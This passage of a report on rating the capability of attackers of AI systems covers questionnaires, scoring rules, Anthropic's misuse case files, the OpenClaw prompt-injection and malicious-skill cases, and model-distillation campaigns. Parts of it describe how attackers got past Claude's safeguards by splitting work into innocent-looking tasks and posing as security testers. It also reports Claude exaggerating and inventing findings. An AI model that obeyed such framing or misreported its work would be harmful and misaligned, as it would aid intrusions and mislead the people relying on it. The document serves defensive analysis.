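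Every point on the scale needs its own description, preferably with an example. Many questionnaires describe only the two ends and leave raters to decide what a 2 or a 4 means. Zhang's tiers for money and time avoid this by giving amounts and durations. Skill is harder to describe because it has no unit, so the descriptions have to name things that a skilled attacker can do and a less skilled one can't.

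Raters also need a "don't know" option. Without one, many will choose 3, and a reader can't tell that 3 from one based on evidence. When a rater answers "don't know", the analyst can calculate the result twice, once with the lowest possible score for that item and once with the highest. Suppose a criminal group scores 3, 2, 3, 3 and 4 on five items, and nobody knows what access it has to the target. Its average over six items lies between 2.67 and 3.33. If the difference changes the decision, the organisation can investigate the group's access next.

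Next to each score, the rater should record the evidence, its source and date, and whether somebody observed the behaviour or inferred it. This lets a colleague challenge one score without redoing the whole form. The date matters because a method that was difficult last year may now be available as a free tool.

Finally, the organisation has to choose who answers. The developers who filled in FRAME's forms worked closely with the systems. Such developers can explain what feedback a model gives its users or how the company checks its training data, but they may know nothing about the criminal groups that attack such companies. It makes sense for threat intelligence analysts to answer the items about skill, money and people, and for engineers to answer those about access. At least two people should score each item separately before discussing it, so that the organisation can measure rater agreement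 later.

Some researchers are exploring whether language models could answer in place of experts. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a model to imagine that it is a whole population of experts from security operations centres. Another prompt allows "I don't know" as an answer to multiple-choice questions but not to ratings from 1 to 5, so the model has to give a number even when it has no basis for one. A model's answers could be a useful second opinion on public evidence, but they can't replace the judgement of people who know about incidents the organisation has not disclosed.

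### Repairing a vague item

People read one item in the *Risk Rating Methodology*, a questionnaire about application flaws, in opposite ways. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes the questionnaire. The item is "How technically skilled is this group of threat agents?" The answers run from "no technical skills", which scores 1, to "security penetration skills", which scores 9. Higher scores mean that an attack is more likely to succeed.

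Some users took the item to mean the skill that the attack requires. The scores are backwards on that reading, because an attack that anyone can carry out is more likely than one that needs an expert. OWASP's *User contributions* (2018) lists an edit from May 2018 that reversed the scale, giving the least skill a 9 and the most a 1. Others changed it back. The last five edits as of August were all users undoing one another's changes, according to the discussion page archived by OWASP (2018).

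Both sides had a reasonable argument. One editor imagined a flaw that exposes every credit card number at a single click, so that exploiting it takes no skill. Its skill score would be 1 on the original scale, which lowers the calculated risk. The other editor replied that "ease of exploit" already covered how easy the attack was, and that the skill item was about the people a company expects to face. A flaw in a system that foreign states want to attack poses more risk than the same flaw in an entertainment product they don't care about, and only the skill item can reflect this difference. The second editor's reading fits the method better, but an item that needs this much explanation is badly written. OWASP now warns readers about the long debate, suggests other methods, and refuses further changes to the skill item.

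A repaired version for attackers of AI models could look like this.

| | OWASP's item | Repaired item |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How technically skilled is this group of threat agents? | What is the hardest attack on an AI model that this attacker has carried out in the past two years? |
| Lowest answer | No technical skills (1) | 1: Used someone else's attack unchanged, such as a jailbreak prompt from a forum |
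| | Some technical skills (3) | 2: Varied a published attack by trial and error, such as by rewording a prompt |
| | Advanced computer user (5) | 3: Changed published attack code so that it worked on a different model |
| | Network and programming skills (6) | 4: Wrote a new program for a published method, such as training a stand-in model to find misleading inputs |
| Highest answer | Security penetration skills (9) | 5: Used a method that nobody had published |
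| No evidence | No option | Don't know |
| Support | None required | Incident, date and source; observed or inferred |

The new question can only be about the attacker, and a separate item can cover what the attack requires. The answers are also more clearly ordered. In the original, "advanced computer user" and "network and programming skills" are partly different kinds of skill, and someone could have either without the other.

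The repaired item still measures only what an attacker is known to have done, so an expert who has never needed more than a borrowed prompt gets a 1. Raters should therefore treat the score as a minimum. They should also note any help from an AI model, because a program that a model wrote is evidence of capability but not necessarily of the attacker's own skill.

### Other published instruments

OWASP has three more items about the attacker:

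- Motive is how much reward the attacker can expect: low or none (1), possible (4) or high (9).
- Opportunity is what the attack requires: full access or expensive resources (0), special access or resources (4), some (7) or none (9).
- Size is how large the group of possible attackers is: developers or system administrators (2), intranet users (4), partners (5), authenticated users (6) or anonymous internet users (9).

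The user averages these four scores with four more about the vulnerability, such as how easy it is to discover. An average below 3 means low likelihood, 3 to just under 6 is medium, and 6 or more is high. OWASP advises assuming the worst-case attacker.

This is a reasonable way to decide which software flaws to fix first, but it profiles attackers poorly because only the skill item measures capability. Motive measures intent, opportunity depends on the attack, and size counts everyone who might attack rather than the members of a team. A system administrator who can copy a company's models gets a low score for size because the company has few administrators. The scale also seems hard to apply consistently, since four of the eight scores in OWASP's own worked example are not among the options for their items.

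OWASP lets users add items, weight them, and adjust the scores until the results match the ratings of a team of experts. This can make the form more consistent with the experts, but it doesn't show that their ratings are right.

Product certification uses a different kind of questionnaire, which measures how much an attack demands of the attacker. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) describes a version for cars. The analyst adds up points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the system, window of opportunity and equipment that the attack requires. A total of 0 to 9 means that basic attackers could carry it out, while 25 or more means that even those with high "attack potential" could not. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) applies similar factors in EU cybersecurity certification. An earlier document of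 the same name, the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2020), explains that the points for discovering an attack and for carrying it out are added together because the complete attack consists of both.

The steps between answers are deliberately uneven, so the choice of points matters. In the 2023 description, an attack gets 4 points for time if it takes up to a month and 10 if it takes up to six months. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) gives 17 points for up to six months. Suppose an attack takes five months, needs a proficient attacker (3 points) and an easy window of opportunity (1 point), and uses only public information and standard equipment. It scores 14 with the older value for time and 21 with the newer one, which moves it from the "moderate" band to "high".

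*Automotive Hardware Attacks* also shows that such a score can quickly become outdated. The first person to attack a type of component may need months to study it, but once they publish the procedure, others need only the instructions and the same equipment. Publication can change the points for time and expertise by up to 16, while the band for "moderate" is only 6 points wide.

Researchers have used the points method for at least one kind of AI system. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on the cameras of self-driving cars, rates published attacks on five factors. It rates knowledge by whether the attacker knows everything about the target, part of it, or nothing about its internals. It rates the window of opportunity by the distance at which the original researchers tested the attack. These ratings describe attacks rather than attackers, but an organisation could use them alongside an attacker's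 profile by checking whether the attacker has what each attack requires.

### A "danger" score for industrial systems

*Modeling Attacker "Danger" Based on Classification and Cyber-Physical System Security* (Umanskiy, Korol and colleagues) proposes a weighted score for attackers of industrial control systems and other computers that operate physical equipment. Experts rate an attacker's computing resources, money, speed, motivation and probability of carrying out a threat. Each rating is 1 (critical), 0.75 (high), 0.5 (medium), 0.25 (low) or 0.001 (very low). A formula combines the resources and speed into a capability weight and multiplies it by probability and motivation.

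The formula joins numerical ratings with the symbols for set intersection and union, but Umanskiy and colleagues do not explain how to calculate the result. An analyst might take the lowest of the ratings for computing, money and speed, or multiply them. For a state service rated 0.25 for speed and 0.75 for everything else, taking the lowest gives a danger weight of about 0.14 and multiplying gives about 0.08.

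The treatment of time is worse because slower attacks get lower ratings. An attack that takes a day gets 1, one that takes a year gets 0.25, and an attacker with effectively unlimited time gets 0.001. If the danger weight is based on the lowest rating, a criminal gang that can strike within a day and is rated 0.5 on everything else gets a weight more than 200 times that of a state service rated 0.001 for speed. Speed matters to a defender who has to react, but a capability score should not rate attackers lower for being patient. RAND and Zhang both treat a longer operation as a sign of greater capability.

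Umanskiy and colleagues also include a table of the system layers each type of attacker can reach. The rows for vandals and cyberterrorists are identical, although the text describes vandals as very limited and cyberterrorists as able to attack every layer. The researchers report testing only a program that sorts threat descriptions into categories, so there is no evidence that the danger scores are accurate.

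### The lack of a validated questionnaire

Nobody appears to have validated a Likert questionnaire for attackers of AI systems. Validation would mean showing that different people give the same attacker similar scores, and that the scores predict something about what attackers do. In an early paper, *A Methodology for the Assessment of the Capability of Threat Agents*, Jones complained more broadly that nobody could model or quantify threats to information systems in a meaningful or repeatable way.

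Zhang's matrix comes closest to such a questionnaire, but it focuses on misuse and has not been independently tested. FRAME does cover attacks on machine-learning systems, and outside experts have judged its results, but it measures very little about the attacker.

### How FRAME works

FRAME's form has 33 questions. Eleven are about how severe different kinds of harm would be, and four are about the model and its data. The other eighteen are about how feasible attacks are for the chosen attacker, for example how easily the attacker could tamper with the training data, what feedback the model gives, and how much the attacker knows about its design. ChatGPT rewrites the questions to fit the system. For the shopping site, a question about compromising training data becomes one about getting manipulated reviews into the dataset.

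Shapira and colleagues convert the answers about feasibility and harm to numbers from 0 to 1 and calculate a risk score for each attack in a fixed list. Suppose, for example, that an attacker repeatedly submits altered reviews to find ones that the model ranks too highly.

1. **Feasibility.** FRAME multiplies the scores for everything this attack needs. The general factors are how the owner prepares the model's inputs, how well the owner checks them, and what feedback users get. If they score 1, 0.75 and 0.5, their product is 0.375. FRAME then multiplies this by how easily the attacker can submit inputs digitally. If that scores 1, the result is still 0.375. A separate calculation covers physical attacks, such as placing a misleading object in front of a camera, which don't apply here.
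2. **Rescaling.** FRAME takes the logarithm of the result, after adding a tiny constant to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. It then stretches the scale so that the least feasible attack on the list gets 0 and the most feasible gets 1. If those two attacks started with 0.01 and 0.75, this one gets about 0.84.
3. **Success rate.** FRAME looks up how often similar attacks have succeeded in published research. If there is no exact match, it uses less similar cases and gives them less weight. With a success rate of 0.8, the likelihood is 0.84 × 0.8, or about 0.67.
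4. **Digital and physical versions.** If an attack has both, the overall likelihood is 1 − (1 − digital likelihood) × (1 − physical likelihood). In this example it stays at 0.67.
5. **Risk.** FRAME multiplies the likelihood by the impact and by 10, with a maximum of 10. An impact of 0.75 gives a risk score of about 5.0.

Some attacks get a risk score of zero regardless of the calculation. This happens, for example, when an attack relies on seeing the model's confidence scores but the system reveals only its decisions.

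The printed formula for impact appears to contain a mistake. It multiplies together 1 minus the severity of each harm that the attack causes, so a severity of 0.75 gives an impact of 0.25, and the risk score in the example falls from 5.0 to 1.7. A harm of maximum severity would give no risk at all. But Shapira and colleagues write that impact rises with both the number and the severity of harms. They probably meant to subtract the whole product from 1, which would make the formula match that description. Anyone who builds a tool from the paper should check the formula before using it.

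FRAME rescales each attack's feasibility score relative to the other attacks on the same form, so an owner can't use the scores to tell which of two attackers is more capable. If a weaker attacker found every attack ten times less feasible, the gaps between the logarithms, and so the scores, would stay the same apart from the small effect of the added constant. The scores can still help an owner decide which attack by a given attacker to worry about first.

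The questions don't help much with this either. Shapira and colleagues say the method evaluates the attacker's skills and resources in detail, but no question asks directly about skill, money or staff. Owners have to consider these when answering how "easy" something is. The success rates come from academic papers, so they reflect what researchers achieved. FRAME adjusts them for the type of system but not for the attacker's skill, which probably overstates the danger from unskilled attackers.

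### How well FRAME performed

Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six systems in use at different organisations. Developers and researchers who worked with each system filled in the form, then said whether they agreed that the top-ranked attacks were the most serious. Three experts in attacks on machine learning also discussed each case and agreed on scores from 1 to 10 for the overall accuracy of the ranking, and for the accuracy and relevance of each of the top five attacks.

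| System | Attacker | Overall accuracy | Accuracy of top five (average) | Relevance of top five (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of product reviews | Someone posing as a buyer | 9 | 8.8 | 8.4 |
| Malware filter for email | Outsider who sends emails | 9 | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| Traffic steering in a mobile network | One or more malicious user devices | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ranking of product images | Seller | 8 | 8.8 | 8.4 |
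| Beam control on a communications satellite | One or more malicious user devices | 10 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Relevance scoring of products | Seller | 8 | 9.4 | 8.2 |

The mean for overall accuracy was 9, and Shapira and colleagues report averages of 9.2 for the accuracy of individual attacks and 8.9 for their relevance. The system owners broadly agreed with the rankings in all six cases. The experts gave an attack that reconstructs training data from the product relevance system only 2 out of 10 for relevance, although FRAME had also given it a very low risk score. They also recommended adding a question about how many queries an attack needs, because a large number may attract attention.

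These results are encouraging but are weak evidence of accuracy. The experts saw FRAME's ranking before they judged it, and people often find a plausible list convincing. Having them rank the attacks first and then comparing the lists would have been more informative. Because the experts scored jointly, the results also don't show how much they disagreed. Each system had only one attacker, so the trial didn't test whether FRAME responds sensibly to a different one. The database also has errors. When the researchers checked 50 of the records ChatGPT had extracted from papers, the average accuracy was 0.8.

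### Combining the answers

Suppose an AI company has used a six-item form to rate a criminal group and an insider. The insider is an employee with little technical skill who knows the company's systems well and can already log in to many of them.

| | Skill | Target knowledge | Money | People | Time | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Insider | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

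The company could combine the scores in several ways.

| Rule | Criminal group | Insider | Who ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.83 | 2.83 | Neither |
| Product of scores divided by 5 | 0.0276 | 0.0064 | Criminal group |
| Highest item | 4 | 5 | Insider |

An average suits questions about general capability, when a strength in one area can make up for a weakness in another. This is sometimes realistic, because money can often buy tools or staff. Adding the scores, as Anthropic does with its risk score for banned accounts, ranks attackers the same way as averaging when every attacker has answers to the same items. Both rules treat the steps of an ordinal scale as equal, which is questionable, and here both hide the differences between the two attackers.

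Multiplication suits an attack that requires every item, because high scores on some items can't fully make up for a low score on another. The group comes first because it has no score below 2, while the insider has three 1s. But very few attacks require all six items. Copying a model's weights from a server that the insider already uses might depend mainly on target knowledge, time and access. Multiplying only those scores gives the insider 0.80 and the group 0.128. For an outside attack that depends on skill, money and people, the group gets 0.216 and the insider 0.008. The analyst should therefore multiply only the items that each attack requires, and this is one of FRAME's best features.

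Products also shrink as the number of items grows, so a product of three items isn't comparable with a product of six. They also depend heavily on the value assigned to the lowest answer. Dividing by 5 turns a 1 into 0.2, but an analyst could just as reasonably make the lowest answer 0 and the highest 1, and the insider's product over all six items would then be zero. This makes sense if an answer of 1 means that the attacker has none of something essential, but not if it means "a little".

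Scoring attackers by their highest item is useful for screening. A company that wants to know which attackers deserve a closer look should not dismiss someone with a 5 for access just because they have no money. But almost every attacker is good at something, so the rule will flag too many of them if the company uses it to set budgets. It also treats all strengths alike, even though a 5 for time may only mean that the attacker is unemployed.

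When a company is choosing defences, it is often better to set a minimum score for each item an attack requires and check whether the attacker meets them all than to calculate a total. If stealing the weights from inside requires at least 4 for both target knowledge and access, the insider qualifies and the group doesn't. This method uses only the order of the scores, and it shows which requirement the company could make harder to meet.

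It also shows what the group lacks and could gain by recruiting the insider. Together they would score 3, 5, 3, 3, 4 and 5, with an average of 3.83 and a product of about 0.17, roughly six times the group's product alone. Neither of the original forms describes this combined attacker, so the company should fill in a third if it considers recruitment plausible.

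## Using records of past investigations

A case file is an investigator's record of one attacker or operation. Case files show what attackers have done, so analysts can use them to correct questionnaire scores. AI developers hold many case files because people who attack with an AI model leave a log of their requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones, so they are good evidence of what some attackers can do but not of how common such attackers are.

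### What to extract from a case file

An analyst should look for the attacker's tools, errors, persistence and response to a block.

Tools are the best evidence of skill when the attacker made or changed them. A lone French-speaking activist, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029, broke into at least four websites through an undocumented flaw in the WordPress publishing software. (GTG stands for "generative threat group", Anthropic's label for attackers who abuse AI.) Attacking an unknown flaw makes someone an "expert" on the STIX scale. But this attacker used Anthropic's model Claude to develop and debug the attack, so the case supports a high score for capability more than for skill.

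An attacker who makes mistakes in one area may be skilled in another. An extortionist known as "frkoo" built a system that searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and access keys, but also exposed the address of one of their own servers and several of their own access tokens. A profile therefore needs separate entries for secrecy and engineering.

Persistence is how long an attacker keeps trying and how many routes they try. A Russian-speaking criminal, GTG-50020, attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen ways of reaching an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. But the length of a campaign has become harder to interpret. GTG-10007, an espionage group that included two Chinese undergraduates, had AI agents that kept looking for software flaws while the operators were away. A month of activity may therefore involve only a few days of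 human work.

An attacker's response to being blocked is often the most useful evidence, because the defender knows exactly what obstacle the attacker faced. GTG-20006, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware, and to rewrite and rebuild the malware until it was no longer detected. An attacker who disappears after a block is harder to judge. They may lack the skill to continue, but they may also have lost interest or moved to a service that the defender can't see.

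Analysts can turn these observations into codes, for example like this:

| Evidence | Code 1 | Code 2 | Code 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Uses public tools unchanged | Adapts public tools or connects them in a new way | Makes tools that have no public equivalent |
| Errors | Exposes their own identity or servers | Makes mistakes that slow the operation | Makes no visible mistakes |
| Persistence | Gives up within a day | Continues for days or weeks | Continues for months, or returns after a ban |
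| Response to a block | Stops, or repeats the same attempt | Switches to a ready alternative, such as another account | Changes the method to defeat the block |

Each row also needs a "not observed" code, because a file with no record of the attacker being blocked is not evidence that the attacker adapts badly. The analyst should note next to each code whether the attacker, a hired helper or an AI model did the work. Two people should code each file separately, as with the questionnaire.

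### Revising a score

An attacker's past successes show the minimum it is capable of. If it has written a working tool, it can write tools, even if raters previously thought otherwise. Failures are weaker evidence of low ability, because a capable group can perform badly on occasion or meet an unusually good defence.

Most evidence falls between these cases, and raters can weigh it with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability. Suppose the raters gave a criminal group a 3 for skill, as in the earlier example, and think there is a 30% chance that its true level is 2, a 50% chance that it is 3 and a 20% chance that it is 4. They then learn from a new case file that the group rewrote a blocked tool within a day. They judge that a level 2 group would manage this 10% of the time, a level 3 group 30% and a level 4 group 60%.

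Multiplying each starting chance by the matching percentage gives 0.03, 0.15 and 0.12, which add up to 0.30. Dividing each by 0.30 gives the new chances: 10% for level 2, 50% for level 3 and 40% for level 4. The best single score is still 3, but level 4 is now twice as likely as before.

If an AI agent rewrote the tool, less skilled groups could have done it too, so the raters might change the three percentages to 30%, 40% and 50%. The new chances would then be 23%, 51% and 26%, close to the starting chances. The group is still more capable than before, because it can now replace a blocked tool in a day. Anthropic similarly concludes that the sophistication of an operation no longer reliably indicates who is behind it.

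The percentages are judgements, and raters will disagree about them, but writing them down at least shows where they disagree. Analysts also need to count each incident only once, because articles about the same intrusion usually repeat the same evidence.

### Anthropic's study of 832 accounts

Guru and colleagues coded case files on a much larger scale. Anthropic's automated safeguards and investigators had identified the 832 accounts between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers summarized each account's activity, extracted the techniques and matched them to ATT&CK. This gave 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics then in the catalogue.

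Their risk score, called the AI Risk Enablement Score or ARiES, runs from 0 to 100 and is the sum of three parts.

| Part | Points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | How clear the attacker's intent is, technical sophistication, threat intelligence about them, and their efforts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How far the model can enable the harm, and how risky the interface is; interfaces that allow automation score highest |
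| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential consequences, as judged by automated classifiers and investigators |

Claude graded the attacker's technical sophistication from their prompts and use of tools. It considered how much expertise the work required, how skilled the operator seemed, whether the tools were custom-made, and how deep the attacker's abilities went.

Risk formulas often multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the whole risk zero. Guru and colleagues added them instead, to identify accounts that deserved attention even when one of the three was missing. Their examples include an inexperienced user who experiments with a coding agent and accidentally produces an attack that can spread by itself, and an attacker who has built working malware but has no known victim. Multiplication would give both a zero, although Anthropic would want to know about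 them. With addition, an account that gets zero for impact can still score up to 70. The drawback is that the score does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Most attackers wanted help with preparation, and 560 of the 832 used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, moving from one machine to another inside a network they had already entered. Those 54 had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, and lateral movement was the technique most strongly associated with high-risk attackers.

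Two traditional signs of a dangerous attacker, the number of techniques used and technical sophistication, correlated only weakly with risk (0.27 and 0.28). When the researchers dropped sophistication from the risk score, the ranking of the 832 accounts hardly changed. The rank correlation between the old and new orders was 0.96, and the top six stayed in the same order. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) adds that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. TechTarget reports that less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted actions in a related analysis by Anthropic and the telecoms company Verizon involved uncommon techniques.

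### The espionage group GTG-1002

GTG-1002, the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign, had the highest score, the maximum of 100. It used 30 techniques from 13 tactics. The median attacker used 16 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk attackers used about as many as GTG-1002, and several low-risk ones used more than 30. Guru and colleagues conclude that the group stood out because of how it linked its techniques with AI agents, which ATT&CK had no entry for.

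Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirms a handful of successful intrusions among the roughly 30 targets. The group built a framework that split each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own, such as scanning a server or testing a password. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

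Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reports that security experts are sceptical of this estimate. Anthropic inferred the figure from the speed, volume and pattern of requests, which outsiders cannot examine. The exact percentage matters little for a profile, because even a much lower one would mean that a few operators ran many intrusions at once.

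On the coding scheme above, GTG-1002 gets a 2 for tools because it relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, and its own programming mostly connected them to Claude. It also gets a 2 for errors, with a note that the model made them. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting login details that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. Persistence is at least 2, since the work continued over several days and the group apparently handed its access to other teams. Anthropic banned the accounts but does not describe how the group responded, so the last code is "not observed". These are middling codes for an attacker that Anthropic calls highly sophisticated. The group's strength was organising ordinary tools on a large scale, and a profile should record that separately from the skill needed to make new ones.

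### Does skill really matter so little?

The 0.96 correlation between scores with and without sophistication mainly shows that sophistication had a small weight in the score. Sophistication is one of several components of a part worth 35 points, so dropping it was unlikely to change the ranking much. Suppose the points for sophistication vary about a third as much between accounts as the remaining points do. If the correlation between these two sets of points is 0.28, the scores with and without sophistication will have a correlation of about 0.96. If the two sets are uncorrelated, the figure is still about 0.95.

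The correlation of 0.28 is better evidence, but the way Anthropic chose the accounts may have lowered it. Investigators are more likely to notice and document an attacker who is either skilled or plainly harmful. The data therefore leave out unskilled people who achieve nothing, and including them would strengthen the correlation between skill and risk. The most skilled attackers may also be missing because they hid well. Errors in Claude's grading would weaken the correlation further, and Guru and colleagues don't report comparing its grades with those of human experts.

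A bigger problem is that nobody has checked the score against real harm. Impact includes potential as well as actual consequences, and the other two parts measure things that might lead to harm. The study therefore shows that skill is a weak guide to risk as Anthropic defines it, which may not match the damage attackers cause. The finding about lateral movement is also partly circular. Guru and colleagues describe it as one of the most heavily weighted activities in their risk scoring, so people who do it would tend to get high scores anyway.

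The rise from 33% to 56% may mean that attackers became more dangerous, and the shift towards work inside victims' networks supports this. But Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. Scores could also have risen without any change in the attackers, because the vulnerability part of the score depends on what the model can do, and models improved during the year.

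Skill at misusing a model only partly carries over to attacking one. GTG-1002 got around Claude's safeguards by telling a false story and hiding the purpose of each task. That would probably score a 2, or at most a 3, on the repaired questionnaire item about attacks on AI models, even though the group has the maximum risk score.

### Judging skill from conversations

The accuracy of Claude's grading of attackers depends on how well a language model can judge skill from a conversation. *ProfiLLM* offers some evidence, although its purpose is to make support chatbots explain things at the right level. For each message, a language model picks the relevant subjects and scores the user's knowledge of each from 1 to 5. A user who asks how to decrypt ".locky" files after a ransomware attack gets a 5 for malware, while one who writes "My PC wants money to free my locked files" gets a 2.

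Every user starts with a 3 in every subject. After each relevant message, the program calculates a weighted average:

new profile score = α × score for this message + (1 − α) × old profile score

The weight α is 0.8 ÷ (1 + 0.1*i*), where *i* is the number of messages so far on that subject. It falls from about 0.73 for the first message to 0.40 for the tenth, so the profile becomes steadier over time.

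The researchers had 63 people complete their questionnaire and sorted them into novice, intermediate and advanced groups. They used language models to simulate 352 users based on these groups, and kept 1,315 conversations from 263 of them after a quality check. The average error eventually settled between 0.3 and 0.65 points, depending on the subject area. A single message reduced the error by 65% for novices and 55% for advanced users but increased it by 75% for intermediate users. The increase is unsurprising because a starting score of 3 is already nearly right for intermediate users. A small trial with five graduate engineering students gave similar results.

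None of these users was trying to deceive the program. An attacker could easily pose as a novice by using everyday words, because much of the program's score depends on word choice. Posing as an expert used to be harder, but an unskilled attacker can now copy an expert's prompt from a forum or have another model write one. They may still struggle when something unexpected happens, so how an attacker diagnoses a failure is better evidence of skill than how they phrase the first request, although a second model could help with diagnosis too.

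The averaging is also unsuitable for profiling attackers. Suppose an attacker sends nine messages that score 2, then one that reveals expertise and scores 5. The profile rises to 3.2, then falls to about 2.7 after another message that scores 2. This is sensible for a support chatbot, but a defender cares more about the best thing an attacker can do, so an analyst should examine the message that scored 5 and find out whether the attacker wrote it.

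### Records of attacks on AI systems

Public databases of AI incidents describe many failures but few attackers. According to Krawczyk and colleagues, the AI Incident Database contained 5,499 reports of 1,366 incidents in March 2026. It covers harm of every kind, including a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian and a trading algorithm that helped cause a market crash. Nearly every entry identifies the system, the organisation that used it and the people harmed, but the fields for an attacker's intent are optional and contributors often leave them empty.

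The database also relies heavily on news coverage. Its entry on GTG-1002, for instance, includes a news article that retells Anthropic's account (AI Incident Database, *Anthropic details cyber espionage campaign orchestrated by AI*, 2025). An analyst using such an entry should go back to the original report, which has the details about tools and errors needed for a profile.

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is smaller, with 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports on its public site when Krawczyk and colleagues reviewed it. One report describes a model that rates the mood of a neutral sentence about a film differently depending on which country the sentence mentions. This is a real flaw, but no attacker was involved. AVID can help a company find openings in its own systems, which is evidence about attackers' opportunity, but it contains almost nothing about their capability.

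MITRE (2026) looked more closely at attacks in its investigation of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can act across a user's computer and accounts without constant supervision. It analysed four cases from January and February 2026:

- A researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet, collected stored passwords and took control of the software's container by typing requests into the chat.
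- Researchers published an add-on, called a "skill", with hidden instructions that could run any code on the user's machine. They also exploited weaknesses in the skill registry to make it look trustworthy, and MITRE records over 4,000 downloads within an hour.
- A researcher found that one click on a malicious link could give an attacker control of the host computer within milliseconds.
- The security company HiddenLayer hid instructions in a web page that turned the agent into a lasting, remotely controlled foothold.

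MITRE identified seven new techniques from these cases and suggests using a technique's maturity as a rough guide to how likely it is to be used in the real world. This is reasonable for setting priorities. However, all four cases came from researchers, so they show that the attacks work and give some idea of the skill required, without showing that any criminal has it.

The real attacks on OpenClaw users were cruder. Conscia, an IT security company, describes a campaign that planted 341 malicious skills in the registry, about 12% of the total. Most of them delivered Atomic macOS Stealer, an existing program for stealing data from Macs. For a profile, this campaign is better evidence than MITRE's cases because actual attackers ran it. It suggests that the attackers were quick to exploit a new opportunity but did not need to invent anything.

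### Campaigns to copy models

The most detailed records of attacks on AI models in 2026 concern distillation, training one model on the answers of another. Companies often distill their own models, but secretly using distillation to copy someone else's is model extraction. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported in February that three Chinese companies had exchanged over 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, Anthropic had measured much larger campaigns.

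| Company, according to Anthropic | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Approximate daily average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The daily averages matter because the periods differ. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily average was more than three times as high. Both figures are evidence of money and organisation but don't measure skill.

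The companies' responses to Anthropic's defences are evidence of skill. To make copying harder, Anthropic has Claude return a coded reference to its reasoning instead of the full text. Anthropic reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full reasoning. Another company tested more than 12,000 requests, each using a different method to extract the reasoning, then used the successful methods in a larger campaign. These actions deserve a 3 for response to a block.

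Alibaba's response was less inventive. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool, which rates a 2. Zhipu gave up on Fable, a more strongly protected Claude model, and switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's model because their safeguards were weaker. That also rates a 2, but switching may have been the most efficient choice for a company that just wanted training data, so it doesn't prove that Zhipu couldn't have beaten Fable's safeguards.

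Other reports support parts of this account. A joint warning from three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), names six companies and describes systems that automatically switch to another route when a developer blocks one. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a campaign that began by early July 2026 and extracted hidden reasoning from the company's models. The agencies may have relied on evidence from the same AI developers, so analysts should not treat the reports as fully independent.

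OpenAI's case also shows why the wording of a record matters. OpenAI states that the operators manipulated the model into reproducing its protected reasoning and did not break the company's encryption. The headline of Johnson (2026), *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, could still suggest an attacker with rare skill in cryptography, so an analyst should score the method that the operators used. The article also reports that OpenAI linked parts of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot without offering hard evidence. The analyst should keep that link as a separate judgement with lower confidence.

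These campaigns also change the estimate of what model extraction requires. Copying a closely monitored model on this scale took skill in machine learning, but also thousands of false accounts, a network of resellers and staff who could find new ways round each defence. A profile should therefore state which defences the attacker faced.

### Correcting for attackers nobody caught

Skilled attackers are probably harder to detect, so the attackers in past records look less capable than attackers in general. An organisation can correct for this bias by estimating how often it detects each kind of attacker.

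Suppose a company has files on 40 attackers: 30 in a low tier, 8 in a middle tier and 2 in a high tier. It believes it detects 80% of low-tier attackers, 50% of middle-tier attackers and 10% of high-tier attackers. The company can estimate how many attackers there were in each tier by dividing the number of cases by the detection rate.

| Tier | Recorded cases | Share of records | Detection rate | Estimated attackers | Estimated share |
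|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30 | 75% | 80% | 37.5 | 51% |
| Middle | 8 | 20% | 50% | 16 | 22% |
| High | 2 | 5% | 10% | 20 | 27% |

High-tier attackers make up 5% of the records but an estimated 27% of all attackers. A company that planned its defences from the raw records would badly underestimate how common high-tier attackers are.

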